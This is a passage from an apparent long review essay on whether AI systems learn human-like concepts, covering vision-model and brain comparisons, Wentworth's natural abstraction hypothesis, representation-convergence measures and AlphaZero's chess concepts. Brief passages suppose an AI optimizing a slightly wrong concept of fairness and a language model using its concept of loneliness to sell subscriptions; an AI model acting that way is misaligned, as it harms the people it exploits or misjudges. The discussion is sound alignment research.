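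Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that the best networks predicted neural activity better as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, then worse as it rose further. At the peak, they explained roughly half of the variation in neural activity. EVA-02, a 2023 model that surpassed people at labelling ImageNet pictures, predicted neural activity no better than a small network from 2019.

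Linsley and colleagues also had people mark the parts of pictures they considered important for recognition, and compared these with the parts that most affected networks' answers. The network closest to people had undergone adversarial training, in which the training pictures include the small changes that most disrupt the network's answers. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' account, since such training discourages networks from using fragile patterns. More accurate networks resembled people less, and some relied on backgrounds or watermarks.

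Other researchers find that the resemblance levels off instead of falling. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, compared more than 600 networks with eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people. They described the resemblance S by

S = E − A (X + 10^λ)^(−α)

where X is the amount of training data, computation or weights, and the other letters except S are constants that they fitted to the results. As X grows, S approaches a ceiling, E. More training helped on every set of recordings, but by less and less, and more data helped more than a larger network.

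With the usual positive constants, a curve of this shape can level off but cannot fall, so the formula by itself doesn't refute Linsley and colleagues. Gokce and colleagues provide stronger evidence by setting aside a separate group of networks, many of them larger, which followed the predicted curves. The two studies also measure progress differently, with Linsley and colleagues comparing neural fit across networks with different accuracies and Gokce and colleagues comparing it across networks with different amounts of training.

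*Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) found a correlation of 0.53 between ImageNet accuracy and resemblance to the brain across 594 vision models. But a correlation across both poor and excellent models could be positive even if resemblance fell as accuracy rose among the most accurate ones.

The measurements may be part of the problem. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) reports that, on one common measure, the best vision models predict activity in the human visual cortex at least as well as another person's brain does. Many very different models get about the same score, so small differences near the top may mean little. The measure also allows any weighted combination of a network's internal activity that matches the brain, so a network could score well because it encodes a dog's shape, but still identify the dog from the grass behind it. The maps of important regions are better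 evidence of what networks use, and they more strongly support Linsley and colleagues' case that the best networks have become less like people.

### Which differences need deliberate correction

More data and computing power make a network better at its training task, so they tend to remove whichever differences from people make it less accurate. They also make networks of different designs more alike. Gokce and colleagues found that CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, resembled the brain closely after very little training, while transformers resembled it less. With more training the gap narrowed, and transformers could overtake CORnet-S. More training may also shrink one difference between language models and children. Frank notes that the models become able to learn from a few examples in their input, but typically only after training on far more data than any child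 receives.

A difference between networks and people can persist in networks of any size if training doesn't penalise it. One such difference is in how they group things. People readily judge that a dog has more in common with a fish than with a tree. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) compared which of three pictures people and networks picked as the odd one out. On broad distinctions, ordinary networks matched the majority of people only 36 to 57% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. One network placed lizards close to some plants and fruits that had similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

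This is consistent with Saxe and colleagues' finding that their network learned broad distinctions first. That network had to predict properties, and animals share many of those. In ordinary image classification every label is separate, so "dog" is no closer to "salmon" than to "oak". A network can get every label right without learning that dogs and salmon are both animals. A pattern's strength depends on both the pictures and what the network has to predict.

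Muttenthaler and colleagues corrected the difference using a second network. They adjusted this "teacher" to imitate existing human judgements, then used it to judge many more pictures, since asking people about all of them would have been too expensive. They trained other networks on the teacher's answers. Agreement on broad distinctions rose to between 66 and 69%, compared with 62% among people. The networks could exceed the human figure because they were compared with the majority's choice, and individuals often depart from the majority.

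The retrained networks also became uncertain about broad distinctions where people hesitated, and the correlation between their uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. They also did better in 32 of 40 comparisons when learning each category from only one labelled example, and their accuracy on a set of photographs that often mislead networks rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, general-purpose models that Google released in 2025, matched the human judgements about as well as the better ordinary networks, or slightly better, but clearly less well than the retrained ones.

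Linsley and colleagues trained networks to base their answers on the regions that people had marked. This made the networks' decisions more like people's and improved their predictions of neural activity in the inferotemporal cortex. Gokce and colleagues trained networks directly on brain recordings, alternating with ordinary image classification. On most of their data sets, the networks resembled the brain more closely as the number of recordings increased, and there was no clear sign of a limit.

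Lu and colleagues changed the training pictures to follow the development of human sight from birth to the age of 25, using no human judgements or brain recordings. The images began blurred, pale and low in contrast, and became clearer as training went on. This raised ResNet-50's shape score from 34% to 90%. Contrast had the largest effect, as imitating its development alone gave a score of 73%, compared with 41% for blur alone. The network lost some accuracy, but a milder version of the training gave a shape score of 70% and slightly better accuracy than normal training. Poor eyesight in infancy may therefore be one reason why people come to rely on shape.

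A correction may affect only the behaviour that a particular test measures. Lu and colleagues also used pictures in which the elements of a scene form a hidden shape. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures, the method that had worked so well on elephant-skinned cats, found only 14% of the shapes and still grouped the pictures mainly by their scenes. Lu and colleagues' own network found 36%. The general-purpose models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout found between 12 and 21% even when told to look for hidden shapes, though much stronger models have appeared since.

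## Whether the structure of the world leads all learners to the same concepts

Some alignment theorists expect advanced AI systems to share many human concepts, even though some networks identify cats partly by patterns no person can see. They think there are only a limited number of good ways to summarise the world, and any capable learner would find them. The best-known version of this view is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). An abstraction is a summary that keeps the information useful for prediction and drops the rest.

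### Wentworth's three claims

Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims. Abstractability means that whatever matters about a physical system from far away usually fits into a summary much smaller than a full description. Human-compatibility means that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence means that a wide variety of minds would learn and use roughly the same summaries.

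His main example is a gas. Listing the position and velocity of every molecule in a litre of air would take more than 10^23 numbers. Wentworth imagines the molecules as balls that bounce around a box without losing energy. If each collision multiplies an error in a ball's direction by ten, an error of one part in 10^15 becomes as large as the direction itself after 15 collisions. A molecule of air collides billions of times a second, so almost anything an observer knew about individual molecules soon becomes useless. But collisions don't change the total energy, the number of balls or the volume of the box. Those three numbers are enough to calculate the temperature and pressure, which is all someone needs to know about the gas to predict whether the lid will blow off.

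In symbols, if X is the detailed state of a system, Y is something far away in space or time, and S is a good summary of X, then

P(Y | X) = P(Y | S)

so that anyone who knows the summary gains nothing from the details. A gear consists of a vast number of jiggling atoms, but its angle of rotation is all one needs to predict its effect on the rest of the gearbox. The speed of a sled could in principle depend on billions of things, including the phase of the moon and any curses on the hill, but an experimenter who controls about a dozen of them gets a consistent speed.

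The gas example is good evidence for abstractability but weaker evidence for the other two claims. People have always lived in air, yet physicists arrived at the modern concept of energy only in the nineteenth century, so a summary can be available to everyone and still go undiscovered for a very long time.

Wentworth proposed simulating realistic systems in detail, calculating which information is relevant to distant parts of the system, and checking whether people would recognise the result. In an early test on randomly generated networks, two distant regions, each with 110 variables, shared only about 3 to 10 dimensions of information. This supports abstractability, but it couldn't test human-compatibility, because nobody has everyday concepts for the parts of a random network. Wentworth's eventual aim was to build an "abstraction thermometer", a tool that would find the abstractions in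 any environment and display them in a standard form.

### When one mind can translate another's concepts

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two ideal reasoners who make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables. The paper uses two conditions, mediation and redundancy, to determine when one reasoner's variables must be a function of the other's, so that a translation is bound to exist. Mediation means that once you know the variable, learning about one part of the system doesn't help you predict the others. Redundancy means that you can work out the variable from any one of the parts.

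For example, suppose a bag holds two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin and flips it 1,000 times. You can almost certainly tell which kind it is from the first 500 flips alone, or from the last 500 alone, which satisfies redundancy. If you already know the kind, the first 500 flips don't help you predict the last 500, which satisfies mediation.

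Suppose another reasoner explains the flips with its own hidden variable, V, which also makes the two halves independent. If V didn't determine the kind of coin, the first half would reveal the kind even to someone who knew V, and so help to predict the last half, which means the halves would not be independent. So V must determine the kind of coin, and the other reasoner can work out the kind from V even if it has no word for it.

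Wentworth and Lorell also show that no weaker conditions guarantee a translation without further assumptions about the reasoners. The guarantee is simplest when the parts determine the variable exactly. In a blog post also called *Natural Latents*, they announced a proof extending this simple version to looser cases, but withdrew it because of a fatal flaw. The natural abstraction hypothesis also needs most human concepts to satisfy the conditions, which the theorem doesn't establish.

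### Whether senses and aims decide the summary

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that minds share abstractions almost entirely because the minds are similar. A system that sees through a black-and-white camera won't form the concept of blue, and a system with unlimited memory may not need abstractions.

To illustrate how aims influence concepts, the post describes a grid of 36 squares, each randomly black or white, and an agent that can change the colour of any square. The agent scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. A second agent, identical except for its aims, scores points for black squares among the 16 in the middle and white squares around the rim. If neither has enough memory for a separate rule for every square, the first will think in terms of "top" and "bottom" and the second in terms of "middle" and "rim". If the hypothesis applies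 only to minds with similar senses, surroundings, limits and aims, it is close to the trivial claim that identical minds think alike.

Wentworth replied in the comments that minds need similar surroundings to form the same concepts, but not similar senses or aims. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, yet they formed concepts of both once they became capable enough. He accepts that it would count against the hypothesis if generally capable minds with different aims didn't converge. He expects weaker or more specialised minds to use only some of the natural abstractions, and their senses and aims to influence which ones. But he expects the abstractions to form a discrete set, so that a mind either has the concept of a tree or lacks it, and small changes of aim don't produce slightly different tree concepts.

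The grid is an unusually favourable case for the objection because its squares are random and independent, so only the scoring rule gives an agent a reason to group them. In a gas, by contrast, energy is conserved whatever the scoring rule is. How far Wentworth is right therefore depends on how much of the world has structure that, like the conservation of energy, is there regardless of an agent's goals.

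### How cultures and sciences divide the world

Different cultures sometimes summarise the same thing in different ways. Sailors who use charts picture their boat moving across a fixed map. Traditional Pacific navigators pictured a third island, off to one side of the route, and tracked its changing position beneath the stars. Some anthropologists took the island for an emergency refuge, although it could be entirely imaginary. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that both methods track the same quantity, the progress of the voyage. But if people with the same kind of brain found each other's methods so hard to understand, translation between a person and an AI system could be difficult even where it is possible.

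*An Ontology of Representations* makes a similar argument from the history of physics. Falling bodies have a constant acceleration under Galileo's law, but under Newton's theory their acceleration decreases with height, by about 0.03% at an altitude of one kilometre. So Newton's theory strictly contradicts Galileo's law, although it also explains why the law works so well. This is not much of a problem for Wentworth, who claims only approximate agreement.

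Mass is a harder case. In Newton's physics, the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts. In Einstein's, a helium nucleus has less mass than the separate protons and neutrons that make it up. The two concepts give nearly the same results in daily life, but a physicist who treats them as one will make mistakes about nuclear reactions. According to the post, AI systems will probably end up, like physicists, with different concepts for different areas that don't combine into a single picture.

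The post also points out that temperature has a different physical basis in a gas, a solid and a field of radiation. This seems to support Wentworth, since a summary that predicts the flow of heat regardless of what things are made of is just what he means by a natural one. The post's stronger argument is that even the summary of a gas depends on assumptions. When someone removes the wall between two isotopes of argon, an observer who can't tell them apart will notice no change, but one who can has to keep track of how far they have mixed.

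A broader objection in the post is that AI systems learn from data, such as satellite pictures, medical scans and protein measurements, that people chose to collect with instruments they had designed. More such data gives a fuller picture of the world as people measure it, but a learner with other instruments might find something else.

### Convergence as in evolution

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) keeps the prediction that different learners will often arrive at the same concepts, but explains it by analogy with evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct reptiles called ichthyosaurs have very different ancestors, but they evolved similar shapes because they all needed to move through water quickly. Their shape also depends on having a backbone. Squid also swim well, but they have no backbone and look nothing like sharks. Learners would likewise converge if they had similar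 data and selection pressures, but the result might depend on some feature of their design.

The most general pressure on learners is to save memory and computation. An exact description of an apple would take about 10^25 numbers, but a few, such as its position and momentum, are often enough. So, according to the post, almost any mind in this universe would probably think in terms of objects and discover arithmetic. Aliens who live at a human scale would probably also have concepts such as containers, tools and obstacles. If they studied Earth or trained on human data, they might also share the concepts of chairs, money and promises.

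Agreement between image classifiers and people can be fragile. A classifier's concept of an apple matches a person's on ordinary photographs, but adversarial examples can make it label an apple a toaster. In work the post describes, researchers required classifiers to give consistent answers to the same picture at several resolutions. The changes that still fooled these classifiers made sense to people. For example, the attack got an elephant classified as a dinosaur by colouring it green and adding spikes. Networks trained on pictures from the internet can therefore learn concepts much like human ones, but they may need an extra constraint to do so.

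When similar systems learn the same concepts, the cause could be the structure of the world or the similarity of the systems. To tell which, researchers would have to compare learners with different data, senses or designs. Current models are a poor test because most of them share a great deal of human data. A commenter on the post objects that the pressures that matter are to predict well and to use few resources, and that nearly every learner faces them, so the restatement may not differ much from the original. The remaining disagreement is mainly about how many other conditions convergence requires.

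### How researchers measure whether models think alike

The most ambitious test compares models that learned from pictures with models that learned from text. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, named after Plato's idea that people see only shadows of an underlying reality. It suggests that networks' representations grow more alike as the networks improve, because they all approach the same statistical model of the world. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) describes two proposed reasons for this. One is that fewer representations work for a model that has to handle many tasks, and the other is that large networks tend to find simple solutions.

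In the standard test, a vision model receives 1,024 pictures and a language model receives their captions. Researchers can't compare the models' internal numbers one by one, because a given number has no common meaning in the two models. They can compare which items each model places close together. Nearest-neighbour overlap is

overlap = (1/n) Σ_i |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

where n is the number of items, and N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the k items closest to item i in models A and B.

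Suppose there are five items and k is 2. Real models use hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but in this example each model places the items along a line. The vision model places the cat at 0, the dog at 1, the horse at 3, the car at 10 and the bus at 14. The language model places them, in the same order, at 0, 1, 6, 8 and 9.

| Item | Two nearest in the vision model | Two nearest in the language model | Shared |
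|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Dog, horse | Dog, horse | 2 |
| Dog | Cat, horse | Cat, horse | 2 |
| Horse | Dog, cat | Car, bus | 0 |
| Car | Bus, horse | Bus, horse | 2 |
| Bus | Car, horse | Car, horse | 2 |

The models share 8 of 10 neighbours, an overlap of 0.8. Only the horse has different neighbours, which are animals in the vision model and vehicles in the language model. The overlap ignores how far away a neighbour is. The horse is one of the bus's two nearest neighbours in both models, so it counts as shared even though it is 11 units from the bus in the vision model and 3 in the language model.

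An overlap of 0.8 is weaker evidence of similarity than it looks, because two unrelated models would share k/(n − 1) of their neighbours on average, which is 0.5 here. Of the 120 possible ways to shuffle the language model's labels, 16 would give an overlap of 0.8 or more. With 1,024 items and k = 10, the average for unrelated models is only about 0.01.

Global measures also take account of distant items. The most common is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Each model provides a table of how similar it makes every pair of items, and CKA compares the two tables:

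CKA = Σ A_ij B_ij / √(Σ A_ij² × Σ B_ij²)

where A_ij and B_ij are the similarities of items i and j in the two models, after centring the tables (subtracting their averages). Identical tables score 1. Huh and colleagues reported that both local and global similarity increased as models improved.

### The dispute over chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that large models can score well on CKA by luck. A model that uses more numbers to represent each item has more ways to match another model by accident. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing two 10-layer models this way gives 100 chances of a lucky match, and comparing two 30-layer models gives 900.

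Gröger and colleagues therefore shuffled the pairs many times, so that captions no longer belonged to their pictures, and found the best match each time. They took as their threshold, τ, a score that only about 5% of the shuffled versions exceed, and corrected the real score s to

max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

In the horse example, τ is 0.8, so the corrected score is zero. For real models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after correction, and the corrected scores no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. They called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

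*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways at once. CKA covers the whole collection and depends on how similar the items are, whereas neighbour overlap depends only on which items are close. The paper instead compared minimum spanning trees, which join all the items by the shortest possible set of links. Agreement on the links increased with model capability even after correction, but it weakened when the lengths of the links also had to match.

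Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *From Plato to Aristotle* that about 88% of the links that vision and language models share join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the models' agreement on the trees is again mostly local.

They also found that Gröger and colleagues' correction can itself remove a global trend. The layers most prone to chance matches determine the threshold, even if the real match is in other layers. Suppose a small model's best score is 0.5 and its threshold is 0.2, while a large model's best score is 0.6 and its threshold is 0.4. The corrected scores are 0.375 and 0.33, so the correction makes the large model appear less similar. Shi and colleagues tested four families of language models and reported the results on a scale where 1 means that larger models always scored higher and −1 means that they always scored lower.

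| Family of language models | CKA trend with size | Trend after correcting the best match |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues compared the middle layers or the last layers instead of searching for the best match, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question, and their evidence doesn't settle it because LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few to rule out luck. Scaling the representations in another common way reversed the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer, for both neighbour overlap and CKA. So even the local trend, which both sides accept, depends partly on how researchers scale the representations.

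Models may also agree very little even when their agreement is rising. Shi and colleagues measured how many of an image's ten nearest neighbours a vision model and a language model share in collections of different sizes. With 256 images, the typical pair shared about 9%. With 16,384 images, they shared less than 1%, although this was still about 14 times the chance level. A terrier's nearest neighbours may be any other dogs in a small collection but particular terriers on particular sofas in a large one, so the models have to agree on much finer distinctions. *Back into Plato's Cave*, an earlier 2026 study that Shi and colleagues discuss, concluded that the models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute the fall at least partly to the change of scale, but that explanation is compatible with the models agreeing more about broad categories such as dogs than about finer distinctions.

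### Likeness before training, and likeness to brains

Some language models represent texts similarly even before training. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 14 models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The average similarity between models, measured by CKA, was 0.864 with random weights and 0.612 after training. Neighbour overlap also fell, from 0.592 to 0.435. Usama and Chang attribute the early similarity to the transformer design that the models share. Even untrained transformers combine words in broadly similar ways, so each can give similar representations to texts that look alike.

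The size of the difference is uncertain, because some other CKA scores for trained models in the same paper are between 0.83 and 0.90. But the neighbour overlap supports the same conclusion and is far above the chance level of less than 0.01. A high score between two language models is therefore poor evidence that they have learned the same representation of reality. The comparison of pictures with captions is less open to this objection, since nothing in an untrained vision model and an untrained language model links a photograph of a horse to the word "horse".

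Models can also be alike on problems they get wrong. Usama and Chang found higher similarity on problems that most of the models failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830), although the opposite was true in mathematics. They also identified the first layer in each model from which they could predict whether its answer would be right. Similarity averaged 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. The models seem to take in a question in similar ways but produce their answers differently.

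Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that similarity between two models doesn't show what their states represent. Suppose a state occurs in both models whenever they see a dog, and sometimes when they see a horse in bad light. The state might represent dogs, in which case the models are occasionally wrong, or it might represent "dogs or badly lit horses", in which case they are always right. To tell which, Landau and Keren think researchers need to find out how the rest of each model uses the state.

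Comparisons with human brains are also hard to interpret. López-Cardona and colleagues reviewed 25 brain-imaging studies of language models from 2023 to 2025. Most of these studies fitted a linear formula that predicts a person's brain activity from a model's representation of the same material. Larger models generally gave better predictions. But when one study compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the benefit of size shrank or even reversed. Another found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, predicted brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions. López-Cardona and colleagues think the evidence supports convergence between models and brains. It does suggest some shared structure, but it is less clear that improving language models further would make them more like brains. Similarly, the best vision models are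 no more similar to the human visual system than weaker ones, and sometimes less.

### What shared concepts would mean for alignment

Wentworth is interested in the question because people care about things like trees, cars and other people, and not directly about arrangements of atoms. To make an AI system protect trees, its developers must be able to refer to trees in terms the system uses. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, the system's concept of a tree will be close to the developers' concept.

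If convergence holds only for everyday concepts, researchers could still find a system's concept of a dog or a door and refer to it when they train or monitor the system. Methods for reading these concepts might also carry over from one model to the next. This would help considerably, because many instructions and dangers involve ordinary things.

It would help less with concepts beyond human science. Some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, and people may now lack concepts that a more capable system would find just as basic. People could learn some of these concepts, as students learn about zero, but others might be too large. If the best summary of a cell's chemistry took 10,000 numbers, a biologist could know the summary existed without being able to think with it. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem wouldn't guarantee a translation either, because it assumes that both reasoners make the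 same predictions, and a superhuman scientist would make better predictions than a human.

Different learners may not converge on human values either. Wentworth expects the things people care about to be natural abstractions, but he has been less sure about values themselves. A tree has a trunk and leaves whatever anyone thinks of it, but human ideas of fairness probably owe a lot to the history of one social primate, and intelligent insects that lived in colonies might have quite different ones. People also revise such concepts over time. American law gave landowners control of the air above their land to an indefinite height until aircraft made that impractical. An AI system that had learned the old concept of ownership perfectly could not have derived the new rule from it.

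*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* discusses Claude Opus 3, a 2024 Anthropic model that has led some people to think training can find a general concept of goodness. If that concept is natural, other capable systems may find it too, and it should remain reliable when they act on it. If the model's concept only overlaps with the human one, as a classifier's concept of an apple does, it may fail when a system optimizes for it. Suppose a system's judgement of which plans are fair agrees with people's in 999 of 1,000 cases. If it searches a million plans for the fairest, it will misjudge about 1,000 of them. The plan it rates highest may well be one of these, because a bad plan that it wrongly rates as perfect will beat a good plan that it rates accurately. The post leaves open whether the concept is natural or only overlaps with the human one.

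### Why a shared concept is not a shared interest

Even if an AI system had all the same concepts as people, it might not want to learn the same things. All three couriers in the earlier example understood what it meant for the mountain pass to be open, but the careful courier had no reason to find out whether it was. Two agents could agree completely about which animals and vehicles are alike, while one spent its time reading about cats and the other about buses. Neighbour overlap would be 1 in both subjects and would not show this difference.

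Honeybees dance to tell one another where to find nectar. *Abstractions are not Natural* points out that people can learn what the dances mean, but that this took researchers years of study, and that people would do it only if they cared about understanding bees. This is compatible with Wentworth's view that a limited mind's aims influence which natural abstractions it uses. A more capable mind could learn any of them when needed, but it would still have to decide which were worth applying in a given case.

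The same is true of concepts that concern people. A language model needs some concept of loneliness to predict what lonely people write, and it may have learned one very close to the human concept. It could use that concept to write a moving story or sell a subscription. Whether it would try to find out if a particular person was lonely depends on its goals and training.

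## How much of the resemblance is inherited from human data

A language model has a concept of loneliness because lonely people wrote about being lonely. Much of the likeness between current AI systems and people may also come from human data, in which case it is a poor guide to systems that learn mainly by other means. Vision models have much the same problem, since people took the photographs and chose the labels. A better test is a very capable system that learned without human examples, such as AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Researchers have studied in some detail what it learned.

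### How text carries human priorities

People write far more about dogs than about tardigrades, the microscopic animals that live in moss. If a model's training text mentions dogs 1,000 times as often, the model will learn about dogs first, just as Chang and Bergen's models learned common words before rare ones. When people write about something because they think it is worth mentioning, they make a model slightly more likely to learn it.

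Vocabulary reflects human priorities too. The word "weed" covers plants that have little in common except that gardeners don't want them. A model can't predict where the word will appear without learning something about what gardeners want.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that language models get their sense of what is relevant from human text. Any real situation involves far more facts and possible actions than a machine could check one by one. This is known as the frame problem. A person making tea ignores the colour of the neighbour's door, and so does a model trained on many accounts of making tea. The essay concludes that the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, doesn't apply to language models. It argues that an intelligence separated from values would face more possibilities than it could ever search.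 Human text is clearly one good source of a sense of relevance, but AlphaZero acquired such a sense without it, at least for chess.

Text leaves out much that matters to people. Writers skip what they expect readers to know, so few sentences mention that a cup stays where you put it. Some skills, such as balancing on a bicycle, are hard to put into words, and people keep some of their strongest concerns private. Text also gives too much space to unusual events, since newspapers report plane crashes but not the thousands of safe landings. A model can correct for some of this, because people have also written about flight safety statistics. But what it inherits is closer to what people think is worth telling one another than to what they notice or care about day to day.

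### How AlphaZero learned chess

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of how the game will end. The search uses these to explore possible continuations, 800 times for each move in training, and tends to find better moves than the network's first guesses. After the program has played games against itself, gradient descent adjusts the network to lower

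−Σ π(m) log p(m) + other terms

where p(m) is the probability that the network gave to move m, and π(m) is the probability that the search arrived at. The other terms include the error in predicting the result. A language model's pretraining loss has almost the same form, but there people supply the target by having written the next word. AlphaZero's targets come from its own search. Its designers gave it the rules and a way to encode the board, but no human games.

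McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts in the network at many points during a million training steps. They took some concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose authors had written human chess knowledge into it, and coded 116 more themselves, such as whether a pawn is pinned to its king. For each concept, they fitted a probe, a simple weighted sum of the network's internal activity, to predict the concept's value in positions from human games. They scored most probes by

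r² = 1 − Σ (c − g)² / Σ (c − c̄)²

where c is the concept's true value in a position, g is the probe's prediction, and c̄ is the average value. Perfect prediction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

Many surprisingly complex concepts were readable in this way. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), a longer, earlier version of the study by McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, reports an r² above 0.75 for Stockfish's overall score of a position from 64,000 training steps onwards. The probe's typical error was therefore less than half the typical variation in the score. Probes for many concepts did badly on the raw board and on an untrained network, so the network must have learned to compute those concepts.

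The network also learned concepts in a familiar order, starting to value material early, as human beginners do. Material (the total worth of a player's pieces) and space were the first concepts detectably related to the network's judgement of who was winning, at 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility became important only at about 32,000 steps, when many concepts also became readable. By 128,000 steps, the network's relative values for the pieces were close to those people commonly use. Before seeing these results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, examined games between versions from different stages of training. He also concluded that the network had first learned to value material and later to judge attacks on the king.

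The match with human concepts was incomplete. Probes for some concepts, especially ones about pawns, never worked well, though McGrath and colleagues think the probes themselves may be partly to blame. Probes for Stockfish's evaluation of threats became more accurate during training, then less accurate as AlphaZero became stronger. AlphaZero may have moved beyond Stockfish's version of the concept, or begun to encode it in a form that a simple probe can't detect. Most of the patterns the researchers found in the network's later layers remain unexplained. A probe can also succeed because the network encodes something that is only correlated with the concept, so these results are stronger evidence that the information is present than that AlphaZero uses it as a person would.

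### How its openings compare with human history

AlphaZero's choice of first move developed in the opposite direction from human players'. McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of first moves by their entropy, as Lidayan and colleagues did for an agent's experience. White has 20 possible first moves, so choosing among them uniformly at random gives an entropy of log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits.

| Player | Entropy of first move | Equivalent number of equally likely moves |
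|---|---|---|
| People, recorded games from 1400 to 1800 | 0.33 bits | 1.3 |
| Top players, end of the twentieth century | 1.87 bits | 3.7 |
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 bits | 20 |
| AlphaZero after a million steps | 2.86 bits | 7.3 |

In the earliest recorded human chess games, White nearly always began by moving the king's pawn two squares, and other openings became popular only later. AlphaZero started by treating every opening move alike and then narrowed its choice. Part of the difference may come from the human records, which mostly show fairly expert players, whereas AlphaZero's history includes its time as a beginner. A child who has just learned the rules may also open with anything. AlphaZero's training games also included deliberate randomness, which kept even poor first moves from disappearing.

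AlphaZero learned to ignore most chess moves without human data on which were good. Between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, the total probability it gave to four standard replies to the king's pawn opening, out of 20 possible replies, rose from about 20% to 80%. This is a problem for the view that a machine can get a sense of relevance only from values absorbed from people. But relevance is much easier to learn in chess than in ordinary life, because the rules limit the moves and every game has a definite result.

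When neither of two moves is clearly better, AlphaZero's preference between them seems to depend on chance. Many experts now think two of Black's replies in the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, are equally good, though for years players considered one of them, the Berlin defence, slightly worse. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random weights. Two of the networks gave the Berlin defence a probability of about 90%, while the other two gave a similar probability to the alternative reply.

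### Concepts that human games lack

Probing for human concepts can't reveal what people don't already know. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, therefore searched for concepts without naming them in advance. They took positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger, disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse lines that it had considered. They then looked for a direction v in the network's internal activity such that

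v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)

at every step t, where z⁺ is the activity along the preferred line and z⁻ the activity along a worse one. Such a direction might stand for something that the preferred plan increases, such as the activity of the pieces. Reversing the sign finds things that the plan avoids. Among the directions that satisfied the condition, they chose one with few large components, to keep the concept simple.

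Most candidate concepts were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways. They first trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept and tested whether it then played better in new positions where the same concept applied. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only the concepts that were easier to reconstruct from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than on human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest. Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates passed both tests.

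Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
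| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% correct to 47%. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that standard error seems too small. With that mixture of gains and losses, the standard error across concepts can't be much below 0.3, so the improvement is less certain than reported.

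The cause of the grandmasters' improvement is also unclear. The weaker version of AlphaZero learned more from examples of a concept than from random positions, but no grandmasters studied random positions for comparison. The grandmasters may have learned the particular concepts, or they may have learned to look for odd moves whenever a puzzle came from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues, who call the study a proof of concept, acknowledge this possibility but think players at this level already look for such moves.

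In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero moved it further forward, which tempted Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's defences. In one continuation, this allowed White to give up the queen, worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop, worth 6, and still have the better position. If the pawn had not advanced, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster had missed the idea but called it "clever" after seeing it. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas in chess, but this way of combining them seems to be new.

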